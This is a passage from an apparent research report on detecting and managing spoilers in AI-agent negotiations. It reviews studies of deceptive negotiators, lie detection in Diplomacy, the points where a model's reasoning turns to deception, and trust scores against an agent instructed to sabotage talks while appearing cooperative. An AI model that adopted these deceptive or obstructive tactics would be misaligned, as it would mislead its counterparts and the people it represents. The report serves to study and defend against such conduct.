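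Nine of the ten sincere pairs reached an agreement, compared with two of the nine pairs with a false negotiator. Of the other seven pairs with a false negotiator, five ran out of time and two ended when the government broke off the talks.

The false negotiators obstructed the talks while sounding friendly. The table gives averages per company negotiator unless it shows counts.

| Conduct of the company | False | Sincere | What else could explain it |
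|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reply to a message | 33 seconds | 20 seconds | Poor preparation or distraction |
| Time before its first concrete offer | 27 minutes | 17 minutes | Wanting to hear the other side's offer first |
| Made that offer without being asked | 3 of 9 | 8 of 9 | Inexperience |
| Messages about the actual terms | 8.0 | 16.6 | Trying to build a relationship first |
| Mentions of outside constraints, such as shareholders | 3.0 | 0.4 | Real constraints, or an ordinary bluff |
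| Used a representative who could not sign | 4 of 9 | 0 of 10 | A principal that wants the final word |
| Last grant demanded | $333 million | $231 million | Hard bargaining up to the deadline |
| Statements about cooperation | 5.4 | 2.2 | A genuine wish to cooperate |

The false negotiators answered every request for extra email contact but agreed to none of the requests for extra live chats, perhaps because email let them control the pace. They could also have cancelled the second session, but were no more likely to do so than sincere negotiators, with one negotiator in each group cancelling. Glozman and colleagues suggest that cancelling seemed too likely to make the government walk out.

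The government negotiators did not notice when their partner was false. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how much their partner wanted no agreement at all, they gave false partners 2.2 and sincere partners 2.0. They saw only slightly more stalling from the false partners, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Breaking off early would have left them better off than running out of time, but most carried on to the end.

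They did seem to like the false negotiators less, rating them worse on all 14 scales for qualities such as flexibility and professionalism. But the 14 ratings are not independent evidence, because someone who finds a partner frustrating will probably also call the partner stubborn and unprofessional. When the researchers combined related scales into three, none of the differences was statistically significant.

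Several of the differences in conduct are also uncertain. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. Under the more usual two-sided tests, the differences in constraints, cooperative talk and messages about the terms would still be significant, but those in reply time, time to the first offer and final demand would not.

The use of a representative may be only a weak sign of a spoiler. None of the ten sincere negotiators chose one, but with so few cases, the true rate among sincere negotiators could still be as high as 26 percent. At that rate, the use of a representative would raise the probability of a spoiler only from 5 to 8 percent. If the true rate were 5 percent, the probability would rise to 32 percent.

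Glozman and colleagues recommend treating false negotiation as a syndrome, in which no single symptom proves anything but several together should cause concern. This is sensible as long as the symptoms have separate causes. A negotiator might reply slowly, make late offers and avoid the details just because it is unprepared, and counting these as three independent signs would overstate the evidence of false negotiation.

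A more basic limitation is that the experiment compared false negotiators with ordinary sincere ones, who nearly always reached a deal, and not with sincere ones told to bargain hard. Stalling and high final demands might not distinguish a spoiler from a sincere hard bargainer.

Some of the signs would also need to change for AI agents. A language model's reply time depends on its servers and the length of its reasoning, so delay is better measured in rounds without a concrete offer. An agent may lack authority to sign only because its principal is cautious. Talking about cooperation while avoiding the terms seems more likely to remain a useful sign, although nobody in this experiment negotiated with an AI agent.

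### Language before a betrayal

The remaining evidence in a negotiation is what the parties say. The board game Diplomacy is good for studying this because players are free to break their promises. Seven players, each controlling a European power of the early twentieth century, make agreements in private messages and then submit their moves simultaneously. There are no dice, so players depend on each other's support, and a researcher can compare a promise with the move that followed.

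*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) analysed 145,000 messages from 249 online games. The researchers looked for pairs of players who had repeatedly supported each other until one attacked the other, and matched each of these friendships with a lasting one of similar length at a similar stage of the game. They used only messages sent before the last friendly act, to test whether betrayers showed signs of the coming attack.

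The eventual betrayers wrote more positively than players in lasting friendships and used fewer words about future plans than their victims did. A classifier based on such cues identified whether a season came from a friendship that would end in betrayal with 57 percent accuracy, compared with 52 percent for always guessing the more common answer. If the classifier was equally accurate for both kinds of friendship, it would be about 1.3 times as likely to give a warning before a betrayal as otherwise. A single refusal in the example at the start of this section was almost equally strong evidence.

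Niculae and colleagues say that the classifier outperformed the victims, who did no better than chance. The victims' score follows from the choice of cases. The study included only friendships in which the victim was still cooperating, so a player who saw the attack coming and acted first would not appear as a victim.

Predicting when a betrayal would come was also hard. The researchers trained a second classifier to pick out seasons that came just before the last friendly act, which were 14 percent of the total. It had an F1 score of 0.31. F1 combines *precision*, the share of warnings that are right, with *recall*, the share of real cases that get a warning. Flagging every season would have scored 0.25, so the language helped only a little.

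The cues can also reverse. Over a whole friendship, the eventual betrayer tended to be slightly more polite than the victim, though this difference could be due to chance. As the betrayal approached, the betrayer became less polite and the victim more polite. An observer who had learned to distrust politeness would then suspect the wrong player.

### Detecting individual lies

A betrayer may send many honest messages first, so other researchers have looked for lies one message at a time. In 2020, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues published a collection of 17,289 messages from twelve Diplomacy games, in which the senders had marked their own lies. One message marked as a lie was Italy's assurance that everything it had written all game was true. According to *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), the players' instructions defined a lie as something the sender knows to be false and says to deceive.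 Self-labelling avoids having outsiders guess at intentions, but it depends on the players being honest with the researchers. *PU-Lie* (2025), a later study of the same messages, treats the unlabelled ones as a mixture of truths and lies in training.

Lies and broken promises overlap only partly. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* gives the example of a player who breaks a promise and then claims to have typed the order wrong. The excuse is a lie but not a broken promise. Some top players also deceive without saying anything false.

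The senders marked 842 messages as lies, about 5 percent of the total. Only 286 of these concerned moves on the board. Because lies are rare, a detector that raises even a moderate number of false alarms will mostly flag honest players.

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, tried to solve this by asking whether a proposal is too good to be true. Their method extracts the moves that a message proposes and estimates what they are worth to each player, using the value function of Cicero, a program from Meta that plays Diplomacy at a human level. It then calculates three quantities:

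- *Bait* is what the recipient would gain by following the proposal if the sender kept its word.
- *Switch* is what the recipient would lose, after following the proposal, if the sender broke its word.
- *Edge* is what the sender would gain from a recipient that followed the proposal while the sender carried out its own plan.

Suppose a company asks a residents' group to accept the riverside site in return for support on compensation next round. The residents would get 60 if they agreed and the company kept its promise, 35 if they agreed and the company broke its promise, and 50 if they held to their own plan and the company still supported them. The bait is 60 − 50 = 10 and the switch is 60 − 35 = 25. A company planning to break its promise would get 70 with the residents' agreement and 55 without it, so its edge is 70 − 55 = 15. All three are positive, which gives the residents reason to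 be suspicious but doesn't prove that the company will cheat.

Wongkamjan and colleagues fed these quantities and the text of the message into a small neural network. They compared it with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that judged messages in two ways, both using Cicero's predictions of what the sender would do. The test set had 1,000 messages, including 80 lies. The counts below follow from the published rates, so some are approximate.

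| Method | Messages flagged | Actual lies among them | Lies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judges the message directly | 456 | 44 | 36 |
| Language model compares promised with predicted moves | 34 | 5 | 75 |
| Classifier with bait, switch and edge | 20 | 19 | 61 |

Llama 3.1 8B's direct judgement was only slightly better than chance. About 10 percent of the messages it flagged were lies, compared with 8 percent for random flagging. It often treated a difference between the proposed and predicted moves as a lie, although a player usually has several reasonable moves. The model is far weaker than current ones, so these figures don't show how well a newer one would do.

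The classifier wrongly flagged one of 20 messages, which gives it a precision of 95 percent. With so few flagged messages, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 75 percent. The classifier also missed three quarters of the lies, although the researchers had aimed to catch as many as possible so that players would stop and think about suspicious offers. An older detector by Peskov and colleagues had a recall of 17 percent. Its precision was 26 percent according to the results table in *Should I Trust You?*, but 10 percent according to the paper's text.

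In a second test, on games between people and Cicero, the classifier flagged only 1.4 percent of messages. Human reviewers compared the promises with the moves and confirmed 73 percent of these warnings. The games had no lie labels, so the researchers could not calculate how many lies the classifier missed.

Of the 61 lies the method missed in the first test, 41 contained no proposed moves for it to evaluate. The method would miss a false claim of friendship, a false excuse, or a spoiler's vague statement that a package "needs more work."

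The method is also hard to use on spoilers because a party can calculate both bait and switch from its own payoffs, but edge depends on the sender's payoffs. Cicero can estimate these because every Diplomacy player wants territory. In a negotiation with a possible spoiler, a party does not know what the other party wants.

Even a perfect lie detector would be of limited help, because deal-seekers often lie too, as they did in the earlier bargaining experiments. If deal-seekers lied in half of all negotiations and spoilers in every one, a proven lie would raise the probability of a spoiler from 5 percent to just under 10. Repeated dealings could add evidence through trust scores, which are discussed in the next section. The other agents need stronger evidence to penalise a suspected spoiler than to seek votes elsewhere.

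### Where a model's reasoning turns to deception

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a decision to deceive may show up there first. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, try to find the sentence where it does. They use *deceptive commitment* to mean that the reasoning so far has made a deceptive answer much more likely, not that the model has falsely claimed to be bound.

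Researchers built five situations in which an agent can gain by deceiving but is not told to: a card game with bluffing, a maze guide paid per instruction, a financial adviser on commission, a used-car seller, and a job candidate who can invent a better offer from another employer. The invented offer is an ordinary false claim about an outside option. A program can check each answer against the facts, so nobody has to judge whether it was deceptive.

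The method works as follows.

1. The model reasons and answers several times from the same starting point. The researchers keep one honest and one deceptive attempt.
2. They cut the reasoning off after a certain sentence and let the model continue from there 50 times.
3. They count how many of the 50 continuations end in deception.
4. They repeat this at other sentences and look for a sharp change.

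If 10 of 50 continuations are deceptive after sentence 11 and 35 of 50 after sentence 12, the rate rises from 20 to 70 percent, and sentence 12 is probably where the model committed to deceiving. Merrill and Srivastava call any rise of more than 30 percentage points a *commitment juncture*. They applied this test to 100,000 pieces of reasoning from four open models.

Many deceptive attempts had no single turning point, or juncture, although the title suggests one. The share with a juncture ranged from 16 percent for GPT-OSS-20B to 58 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and was below half for three of the four models. In attempts without a juncture, the probability of deception may have risen gradually or been high from the start. When there was a juncture, it came on average between 57 and 67 percent of the way through the reasoning.

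People could usually recognise these sentences. A majority of crowd workers predicted deception in 26 percent of cases when they saw the reasoning up to just before the juncture, and in 79 percent when they also saw the next sentence.

However, the wording did not generalise across situations. Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers to spot junctures in four of the situations and tested them on the fifth, measuring how often a classifier ranked a real juncture above another sentence (50 percent is chance). Classifiers based on words scored between 47 and 54 percent. Those based on the model's attention, meaning how strongly it draws on different parts of the preceding text, scored between 64 and 73 percent, and adding other internal data raised the best result to about 76 percent. This is evidence of some common internal pattern, but a detector with this accuracy would still make many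 mistakes.

The researchers could also reduce deception by altering the model's internal activity. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a brief change near the juncture lowered the average deception rate from 63 to 52 percent, though they tested it on only ten starting points per situation.

Their labels are cleaner than human judgements but not perfect. In the maze, any advice that doesn't follow a shortest route counts as deceptive, even if it was an honest mistake. They also kept only starting points from which a model had been both honest and deceptive, so the results don't show how often models deceive.

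A counterpart in a negotiation could not use this method, because it normally sees the other agent's messages but not its reasoning, and it would need to rerun that agent dozens of times from partway through its reasoning. The company that runs the model might be able to do this, and so might a principal that runs an open model itself. But they would be looking for deception in general, and all five situations involve agents that deceive for ordinary gain. A spoiler like the one in the five-party game might show no turning point, because before it starts reasoning it has already read in its instructions that it should want the talks to fail.

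## Tracking trust across repeated negotiations

One negotiation rarely provides enough evidence to tell a spoiler from a hard bargainer, but parties that negotiate repeatedly can build a record of each other's conduct. Sarker and colleagues designed their five-party game to test whether AI agents can keep such a record and whether it helps them reach agreements.

The same five parties negotiate 20 times in a row, with new score sheets each time. In one negotiation, a logistics company wants permits for freight hubs in Chicago. The other parties are the city's transport department, a privacy coalition, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board, which is the spoiler. As before, four of the five must accept a package within fifteen rounds. In the main setting, the four honest parties' thresholds lie between 60 and 70 points out of 100, and 8 to 10 of the 1,024 packages meet all four thresholds.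 Any of these packages could pass without the spoiler's vote.

Two of the honest agents are hard bargainers. They are instructed to reject a package only just above their threshold unless they have good reason to think the others will concede no more. The other two are deal-makers, which are instructed to accept any package that clears their threshold and includes one or two of their favourite options. A second setting has one hard bargainer and three deal-makers, with different score sheets.

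Besides its cover story, the spoiler's prompt contains tactical advice. For example, the spoiler gains nothing by rejecting a package that will fail anyway, and voting with the majority in such cases makes it look cooperative.

After each negotiation, every honest agent reads the full public transcript and updates a private *trust score* between 0 and 1 for each of the other agents. All scores start at 0.5. In the next negotiation, the agent sees its scores but not the old transcripts. In a no-trust comparison condition, agents start each negotiation with no information about earlier ones. Each condition has ten runs of 20 negotiations.

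### The beta reputation system

The simplest of the three scoring methods comes from online commerce. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed to rate a trader with *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones at

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

This is the mean of a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about an unknown probability. A newcomer gets ½, and a trader with seven good outcomes and one bad one gets 8/10.

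In Sarker and colleagues' version, the language model only counts events in the transcript, and ordinary code does the arithmetic. A party earns a positive count if it accepts an offer that meets its own stated conditions, keeps a commitment, or makes an important claim that the record confirms. It earns a negative count if it breaks a commitment, contradicts itself without explanation, or raises a new objection as soon as the others have dealt with the old one. Refusals alone do not count against it, however many there are.

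With *P* positive and *N* negative counts in the latest negotiation, the update is

*r*ₙₑw = 0.9*r* + *P*/(*P* + *N*),

*s*ₙₑw = 0.9*s* + *N*/(*P* + *N*).

Each negotiation adds one unit of evidence in total, however many events the agent counts, or none if it counts no events. Older evidence loses a tenth of its weight with each negotiation.

Suppose an agent counts one positive and three negative events for the safety board in the first negotiation. Then *r* is 0.25 and *s* is 0.75, so trust falls from 0.5 to 1.25/3, or 0.42. If the agent counts two negative events and no positive ones in the second negotiation, *r* becomes 0.225 and *s* becomes 1.675, and trust falls to 0.31. Trust in a party with only positive events would have risen to 0.67 and then 0.74.

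A patient cheat can exploit such a score. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned through honest sales and by rating each other favourably. Under the update rule above, a party with ten spotless negotiations has a score of 0.88, which falls below 0.5 only after five wholly bad ones. A spoiler that cares about one particular negotiation could therefore behave well until then. A party can also shed a bad score by changing its name. The spoiler in this experiment could do neither, because it had instructions to block every deal and kept the same name.

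### The behavioural rubric and free judgement

The second method is a rubric of five measures that the language model calculates itself, each between 0 and 1. All five can give an honest party the wrong score.

| Measure | How the agent calculates it for another party | Honest conduct that scores badly |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual blame | Among votes where exactly two parties rejected, so that one more acceptance would have passed the package, the share in which this party rejected | Refusing a package that is worse than no deal |
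| Cooperation as proposer | The average share of the other parties that accepted its proposals (here a low value is bad) | Wanting something that most of the group opposes |
| Outlier rejection | The share of its votes in which it rejected and at most one other voter did | Defending a minority interest |
| Targeted failure | The share of its own proposals that failed with exactly two rejections | Misjudging what one voter needs |
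| Vote–priority inconsistency | The share of its votes that contradict its public reasons and known priorities | Changing its mind, or having priorities the others know little about |

The agent chooses a weight for each measure, using the same weights for every party, and adds up the results (with cooperation subtracted from 1) to get an obstruction score. The new trust score is

0.7 × old trust + 0.3 × (1 − obstruction).

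An obstruction score of 0.7 would lower trust from 0.5 to 0.44.

Counterfactual blame and outlier rejection fail to distinguish a spoiler from a hard bargainer when the two block a package together. Theirs are the only two rejections, so both get the full penalty.

Under the third method, free judgement, the agent rates each party's conduct by criteria it chooses, and the same formula combines the rating with the old score. The agents also reported how much weight they gave each criterion. Across six models, consistency and willingness to compromise made up 68 to 80 percent of the stated weight, while obstruction made up at most 5 percent.

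Rewarding consistency is odd here, since a spoiler that always says no is perfectly consistent. Sarker and colleagues found that hard bargainers often saw steady refusals as reliability, whereas deal-makers saw them as inflexibility. In one condition with Grok 4.1 Fast, trust in the spoiler averaged 0.56 among hard bargainers and 0.31 among deal-makers. The other two methods largely removed this difference by giving every agent the same definition of trust.

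### How often the agents picked out the spoiler

An agent counts as detecting the spoiler if it trusts the spoiler strictly less than each of its other three counterparts. A random ranking would put the spoiler last a quarter of the time. With Grok and a Gemini model in the main setting, the agents detected the spoiler in 82.5 to 100 percent of assessments by the fifth negotiation.

The best method depended on the model. Averaged over all 20 negotiations, Gemini's detection rate was about 98 percent with free judgement but 74 to 77 percent with the rubric. Grok's was 95 to 97 percent with the rubric and 75 to 89 percent with free judgement. The beta system came second for both, at 89 to 95 percent, so it is the safest choice for an untested model.

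Using the rubric, Gemini ranked an honest party below the spoiler in about 10 percent of comparisons. When its agents voted on proposals from parties they distrusted, the proposer was usually an honest hard bargainer, as one would expect when the measures penalise hard bargainers and spoilers for the same votes. Some models did not do well with any method. With free judgement, a GPT model that does not reason before answering detected the spoiler only about half the time.

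These rates do not measure how often agents would accuse an honest party, because Sarker and colleagues ran no negotiations without a spoiler in the main experiments or the appendices. Even if all five parties were honest, one would usually have the lowest score, and an agent might single it out, perhaps with a score as low as the spoiler's. The safety board was also the spoiler in every negotiation, so its name or cover story may have made it easier or harder to distrust. Runs with five honest parties would help with both problems.

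### What the scores did for agreement

Some agents saw only the trust scores and a short definition of trust. Others also received instructions on how to use the scores. When voting, they were to treat an acceptable package backed by trusted parties as probably close to the best available, and to be suspicious of the same package from a distrusted party. A deal could pass with one rejection, so when proposing, they were to assume that a party that kept blocking would cast that rejection, and to satisfy everyone else.

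The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Trust scores | Gemini, main setting | Grok, main setting | Gemini, second setting | Grok, second setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 45.5 |
| Beta, scores only | 53.0 | 45.5 | 45.0 | 35.5 |
| Beta, with instructions | 50.5 | 50.5 | 46.0 | 68.5 |
| Rubric, scores only | 48.5 | 41.0 | 43.0 | 37.0 |
| Rubric, with instructions | 45.0 | 52.0 | 42.5 | 58.0 |
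| Free judgement, scores only | 47.0 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 45.0 |
| Free judgement, with instructions | 47.0 | 53.5 | 52.5 | 68.5 |
| All fixed at 0.5, with instructions | 41.5 | 36.5 | 31.0 | 49.0 |
| Random, with instructions | 46.5 | 46.5 | 33.5 | 55.5 |

Scores alone never raised agreement significantly. With instructions, Grok gained 23 points in the second setting under either the beta system or free judgement. Its largest significant gain in the main setting was 12 points. Gemini gained 16 points in the second setting under free judgement but had no significant gain in the main one.

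Sarker and colleagues conclude that trust helps only when agents have explicit guidance on using it. This conclusion fits the results for Grok well, but those for Gemini less so. In the second setting, scores alone raised Gemini's agreement rate by 6.5 to 12 points, and the instructions added at most another 4. None of the three increases is significant by itself, but a real effect of this size could easily fail to reach significance with only ten runs.

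The last two rows are controls. Since the instructions come close to explaining why a vote can be decisive, they might have raised agreement on their own. To check this, the researchers gave agents the same instructions but fixed every trust score at 0.5. Agreement fell by about 5 points in three of the four cases and rose by 3.5 in the other, so the instructions were not much use when the scores did not distinguish one agent from another.

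The random control gave each counterpart a new, meaningless score before every negotiation. None of the changes from the no-trust condition was significant, but Grok's rate in the second setting was 10 points higher, which is a large part of the 23-point gain. Some agents may settle because a proposer has a high score, whether or not the proposer has earned it. In the same setting, Grok's rate was another 13 points higher with real scores from free judgement than with random ones, and this difference was significant.

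### The trust–agreement gap

The instructions could have worked by improving either the scores the agents formed or how the agents used them. To separate these effects, Sarker and colleagues replayed the scores that Grok agents had formed without instructions to agents that had instructions.

In the second setting, agreement rose from 35.5 to 66 percent with the beta scores, from 37 to 65 percent with the rubric scores, and from 45 to 61.5 percent with free judgement. These rates are about as high as when agents also formed their scores under the instructions. The agents therefore already had enough information but had not acted on it. In the main setting, the increases were only 3.5 to 8 points, and chance could explain them.

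The *trust–agreement gap* is the researchers' term for the agreement that agents lose by failing to make good use of their trust. The replay gives a lower bound on this gap, since other instructions might work better. For Grok in the second setting, the bound is 16.5 to 30.5 points.

The 30.5-point gain at the top of that range compares the replay with uninstructed beta scores, under which Grok's agents agreed in only 35.5 percent of negotiations. With no trust scores at all, they agreed in 45.5 percent, so ten points of the gain only returned agreement to that level. Compared with no trust scores, the replay gained 20.5 points.

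Another test also suggests that better detection would not be enough to raise agreement rates. Grok agents using free judgement and instructions detected the spoiler 14 points more often when all scores started at 0.1 than when they started at 0.9, but their agreement rates were nearly the same, at 51.5 and 53.5 percent.

The researchers found no gap for Gemini, but they did not run the replay with it. Gemini reached agreement about as often with the instructions as without them. This might mean that it already used its trust well or that these instructions did not suit it, and its reasoning supports the second explanation.

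### Why the deals still failed

In the main setting, without trust scores, hard bargainers rejected 72 percent of the acceptable packages they voted on with Gemini and 81 percent with Grok. Only about one in ten honest proposals passed among those that all four honest parties could have accepted. Many failed negotiations included the near miss described earlier, in which one hard bargainer and the spoiler rejected such a proposal.

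The hard bargainer in these cases usually distrusted the spoiler already, but almost never saw that its own vote was decisive. Some agents reasoned that the package would fail whatever they did, since the spoiler would reject it. In one case, an agent expected both the city and the safety board to vote no, so it voted no too. The city accepted, and the agent's own vote caused the deal to fail.

Gemini's hard bargainers ignored their trust scores or set them aside in 74 to 94 percent of these deciding refusals, compared with 10 to 16 percent for Grok. One Gemini agent noted that its high trust in the proposer did not oblige it to accept. Gemini's disregard for the scores probably explains why it gained less even though its best scores were more accurate than Grok's. Grok's hard bargainers did respond to the instructions. In the replay, their rejection rate for acceptable packages was 4 to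 8 points lower, and when they settled, they argued more often that the spoiler would keep blocking.

With trust tracking, agents also more often designed proposals to pass without the vote of a party they had given up on. At most 13 percent of the proposals the researchers classified were of this kind when trust was not tracked. The share rose to between 19 and 37 percent with trust scores alone, and to between 41 and 52 percent with instructions.

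Less helpfully, agents turned down good packages because of who had proposed them. Among packages above the voter's threshold, agents accepted those from trusted proposers 9 to 40 points more often than those from distrusted ones. But an agent in this game knows exactly what a package is worth to it, and a package that passes is final, so the proposer's honesty matters only as a clue to whether a better package is still obtainable. An agent that refuses a good deal just because the spoiler proposed it helps the spoiler, and the instructions encouraged this by recommending suspicion of such offers. Instructions to use trust only for counting likely votes might do better, but nobody has tried them in this game.

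Other experiments also found that language models can describe other agents better than they can act on those descriptions. *EnactToM* (2026) tested models on cooperative tasks that depend on what other agents believe. On the hard tasks, Gemini-Pro answered 63 percent of questions about those beliefs correctly but completed only 7 percent of the tasks. Models can fail such tasks for other reasons, so not all of the difference comes from failing to use what they know.

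*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses three possible causes of this kind of gap: the model lacks the ability, has it but doesn't use it unprompted, or represents the right facts without connecting them to its choice of action. Grok in the second setting seems to have had the ability but not used it unprompted, because a few paragraphs of advice changed its votes. Gemini's agents had both the scores and the advice but still disregarded the scores, which looks more like a failure to connect facts to action. They may also have disregarded the scores because they were prompted to be hard bargainers, which made refusal the default.

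### Other models and untested conditions

The detailed results come from two models, chosen partly because they had room to improve. Reasoning models from OpenAI and DeepSeek reached agreement in 95.5 and 94.5 percent of negotiations in the main setting without trust scores. Their hard bargainers also refused about half of the acceptable packages they saw, but settled in time. Trust scores mainly helped these models agree faster. With the OpenAI model, successful negotiations took 5.5 rounds on average without the scores and between 4.7 and 5.4 with them. Replacing Grok with the OpenAI model raised agreement by 54 points, more than twice the largest gain from trust scores, so choosing a better negotiator may matter more than giving a poor one a reputation system.

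Results were mixed for the two models that answered without reasoning first. They often accepted deals below their own thresholds, which makes their agreement rates misleading. With the non-reasoning version of Grok, adding the rubric and instructions cut agreement from 66.5 to 41 percent. The honest parties' average gain also fell by nearly half, so the drop in agreement did not come only from refusing bad deals.

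Each negotiation had only one spoiler, and its prompt stayed the same throughout. Skill at spoiling varied with the underlying model. Honest agents detected a Gemini spoiler in 97 to 99 percent of assessments and a Grok spoiler in 89 to 96 percent. Two spoilers would be much harder to handle under this voting rule, because together they could block any package without help from an honest party. Sarker and colleagues suggest testing several spoilers, and ones that adapt, as well as training agents to use trust instead of only prompting them.

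The experiment also had no spoiler-free comparison, so it's unclear how much damage the spoiler did. An honest fifth party might have accepted many of the near misses, but it would have had its own threshold and might have refused some. Two hard bargainers can also block a package between them. Some of the failed negotiations would therefore probably have failed even with five honest parties.

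## Rules and procedures for handling spoilers

Knowing which party to distrust is useful only if the others can act on it. In the peace processes of the 1990s, outside powers tried to manage spoilers with three strategies, which Stedman calls inducement, socialisation and coercion.

*Inducement* means giving the spoiler what it wants. The spoiler may say it obstructs the peace out of fear and ask for protection, or it may call the terms unfair or unjust and ask for more benefits or recognition. The outside powers then have to judge whether the claim is true. Stedman thinks they often used inducement by default, without asking whether it suited the spoiler.

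*Socialisation* means setting norms of acceptable conduct, rewarding and punishing the spoiler according to them, and trying to persuade it that they are worth following.

*Coercion* includes threats and force, but two milder versions were more common. In the *departing train*, the outside powers reject the spoiler's demands as illegitimate and announce that the process will go ahead on a fixed date with or without the spoiler. In *withdrawal*, they threaten to abandon the process.

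Stedman argues that the right strategy depends on the spoiler's type. Inducement suits a limited spoiler if the other parties can accept its demand. A greedy spoiler needs long-term socialisation and perhaps some coercion, because concessions alone encourage it to ask for more. A total spoiler can be managed only by force or by the "departing train" strategy, in which the peace process goes ahead without it. The table applies these strategies to software agents, using this report's narrower definition of a spoiler.

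| Strategy | Possible form among software agents | Likely response of a hard bargainer | Likely response of a spoiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement | A better package or a side payment | Accepts, perhaps after asking for more | Finds a new objection |
| Socialisation | Rules of conduct backed by trust scores | Follows the rules if doing so pays | Follows the rules and still votes no |
| Departing train | A date on which the others sign without it | Signs in time | Signs, or gets left behind |
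| Withdrawal | A threat to end the talks | Concedes if it believes the threat | Welcomes the threat |

Persuasion, the other half of socialisation, may change a language model's aim but not its principal's, and the principal can restore the original aim in the next prompt.

### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

In Rwanda, the United Nations threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless President Habyarimana set up the transitional government he had agreed to. The threat put pressure on him, but it encouraged the CDR, which wanted the peacekeepers gone. The genocide that followed killed more than 800,000 people. Stedman concludes that threatening withdrawal gives a total spoiler a veto over the peace.

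In Angola, diplomats made the opposite mistake by offering Savimbi a continued role in negotiations after he had gone back to war, which only increased his appetite for power.

Inducement worked better in Mozambique, where money and recognition kept RENAMO in the process. RENAMO still tried to boycott the elections until neighbouring states warned that they would not accept obstruction. The diagnosis that its aims were limited proved right, though experienced observers had disputed it.

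Five cases make it hard to test whether matching the strategy to the type improves the outcome. The same researcher judged both the types and the outcomes, and a party that settles after getting concessions will tend to look like the limited type in hindsight.

A simple calculation shows how sure a group should be before it acts on a diagnosis. Suppose a deal that includes the suspected party is worth 100 to the others, a deal without it is worth 70, and no deal is worth 40. If they keep negotiating, they eventually get 100 from a hard bargainer but only 40 from a spoiler. With *p* for the probability that the party is a spoiler, they should keep negotiating if

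100(1 − *p*) + 40*p* > 70,

which means if *p* is below one half. Ten independent refusals raised *p* to 36 percent in the earlier example, so the group should carry on. But if a deal without the suspect were worth 90, the cutoff would be one in six, and the group should go ahead without it. A procedure that improves the deal available without the suspect therefore reduces the need for an accurate diagnosis.

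### Replacing unanimity with a qualified majority

A *qualified majority* rule requires more than half of the votes but not all of them. It removes each party's veto and also changes how honest parties bargain.

Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, model bargaining among *n* players who divide a sum of money. At the start of each round, each player may announce the least it will accept. Each announcement becomes binding with probability *ρ*, independently of the others, and everyone sees which announcements are binding. A randomly chosen player then proposes a division. If the proposal fails, a new round begins and the money is worth less.

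Under unanimity, there is always an equilibrium in which the players demand so much that they can agree only if at most one announcement binds. The chance of this in any round is

(1 − *ρ*)ⁿ⁻¹ × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

The table shows the results when half of the announcements bind and each round of delay costs 10 percent.

| Players | Chance of a deal in each round | Share of the money lost to delay |
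|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 9% |
| 4 | 31% | 18% |
| 5 | 19% | 30% |
| 10 | 1% | 90% |

No player gains by moderating its demand. To make a deal possible when one other player is also bound, it would have to ask for no more than it could expect by waiting. An equilibrium without delay also exists if commitments are reliable enough. With three players, this requires *ρ* to be at least √(2/5), or about 0.63, and this minimum rises with the number of players.

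The delay disappears under any rule that lets a deal pass without every player's vote. The proposer can leave out the player that demands the most, so players lower their demands to avoid being left out. In equilibrium, nobody makes an aggressive commitment and the first proposal passes. In *New study reveals why unanimity rule causes conflict and delays*, a summary of the research by the business school Hanken, Vanberg says that even an all-but-one rule "completely eliminates the incentive for strategic posturing".

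Private information is another reason to avoid unanimity. In *Legislative bargaining with private information*, Piazolo and Vanberg (2025) study a proposer facing two responders, each of whom privately knows what it would get without a deal. Under unanimity, a responder has a reason to reject the first offer, because refusing suggests that it would do well without a deal. Piazolo and Vanberg find no such incentive under majority rule. A spoiler's refusals also stand out less under unanimity, because honest parties have more reasons to refuse.

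All the players in these models want a deal, and adding a spoiler weakens the case for an all-but-one rule. If one of five parties always refuses and four must accept, the other four must all agree. The proposer can no longer leave out the most demanding of them, so they again have an incentive to make aggressive commitments. To preserve the competition among them, the rule has to tolerate one more refusal than there are spoilers, which here means requiring three votes of five. A spoiler also did much less harm under that rule in the earlier voting example.

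The main objection to majority rule is that the majority can take from the minority. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, when three players decide by majority and delay costs 10 percent per round, the proposer keeps 70 percent of the money, one responder gets 30 percent and the other gets nothing. Under unanimity, each responder gets at least 30 percent in the equilibrium without delay.

### Deadlines and default outcomes

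A deadline limits how long a spoiler can waste the others' time, but the spoiler can also wait for it to pass. The false negotiators in the experiment by Glozman and colleagues did best when time ran out. Whether a deadline helps depends on the *default outcome*, meaning what happens if the parties have not agreed by then.

In Cambodia, the default was to hold the election without the Khmer Rouge. The United Nations mission rejected the group's demands, made the election the deadline for joining the peace process, and redeployed its troops to protect the vote. China and Thailand publicly supported the election date, which made the deadline credible. The Khmer Rouge stayed out, lost influence, and broke apart in 1997. But the mission now depended on the parties that had joined, and it did little about campaign violence by one of them, the State of Cambodia.

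The earlier payoff example shows why such a default can work. The spoiler there should refuse package Q only if it thinks the talks are more than 87.5 percent likely to fail. The others therefore only have to convince it that there is a reasonable chance they will go ahead, and if it refuses anyway, they still have a deal.

For software agents, the rules could name a default package that takes effect if nothing else passes by the last round. A spoiler could then no longer prevent a deal by stalling. However, each party's no-deal payoff becomes whatever the default is worth to it. If the default is package B from the earlier example, which is worth 60 to the residents, they have no reason to accept anything worth less than 60, even though their original threshold was 55. Whoever chooses the default therefore has a large influence on the final deal.

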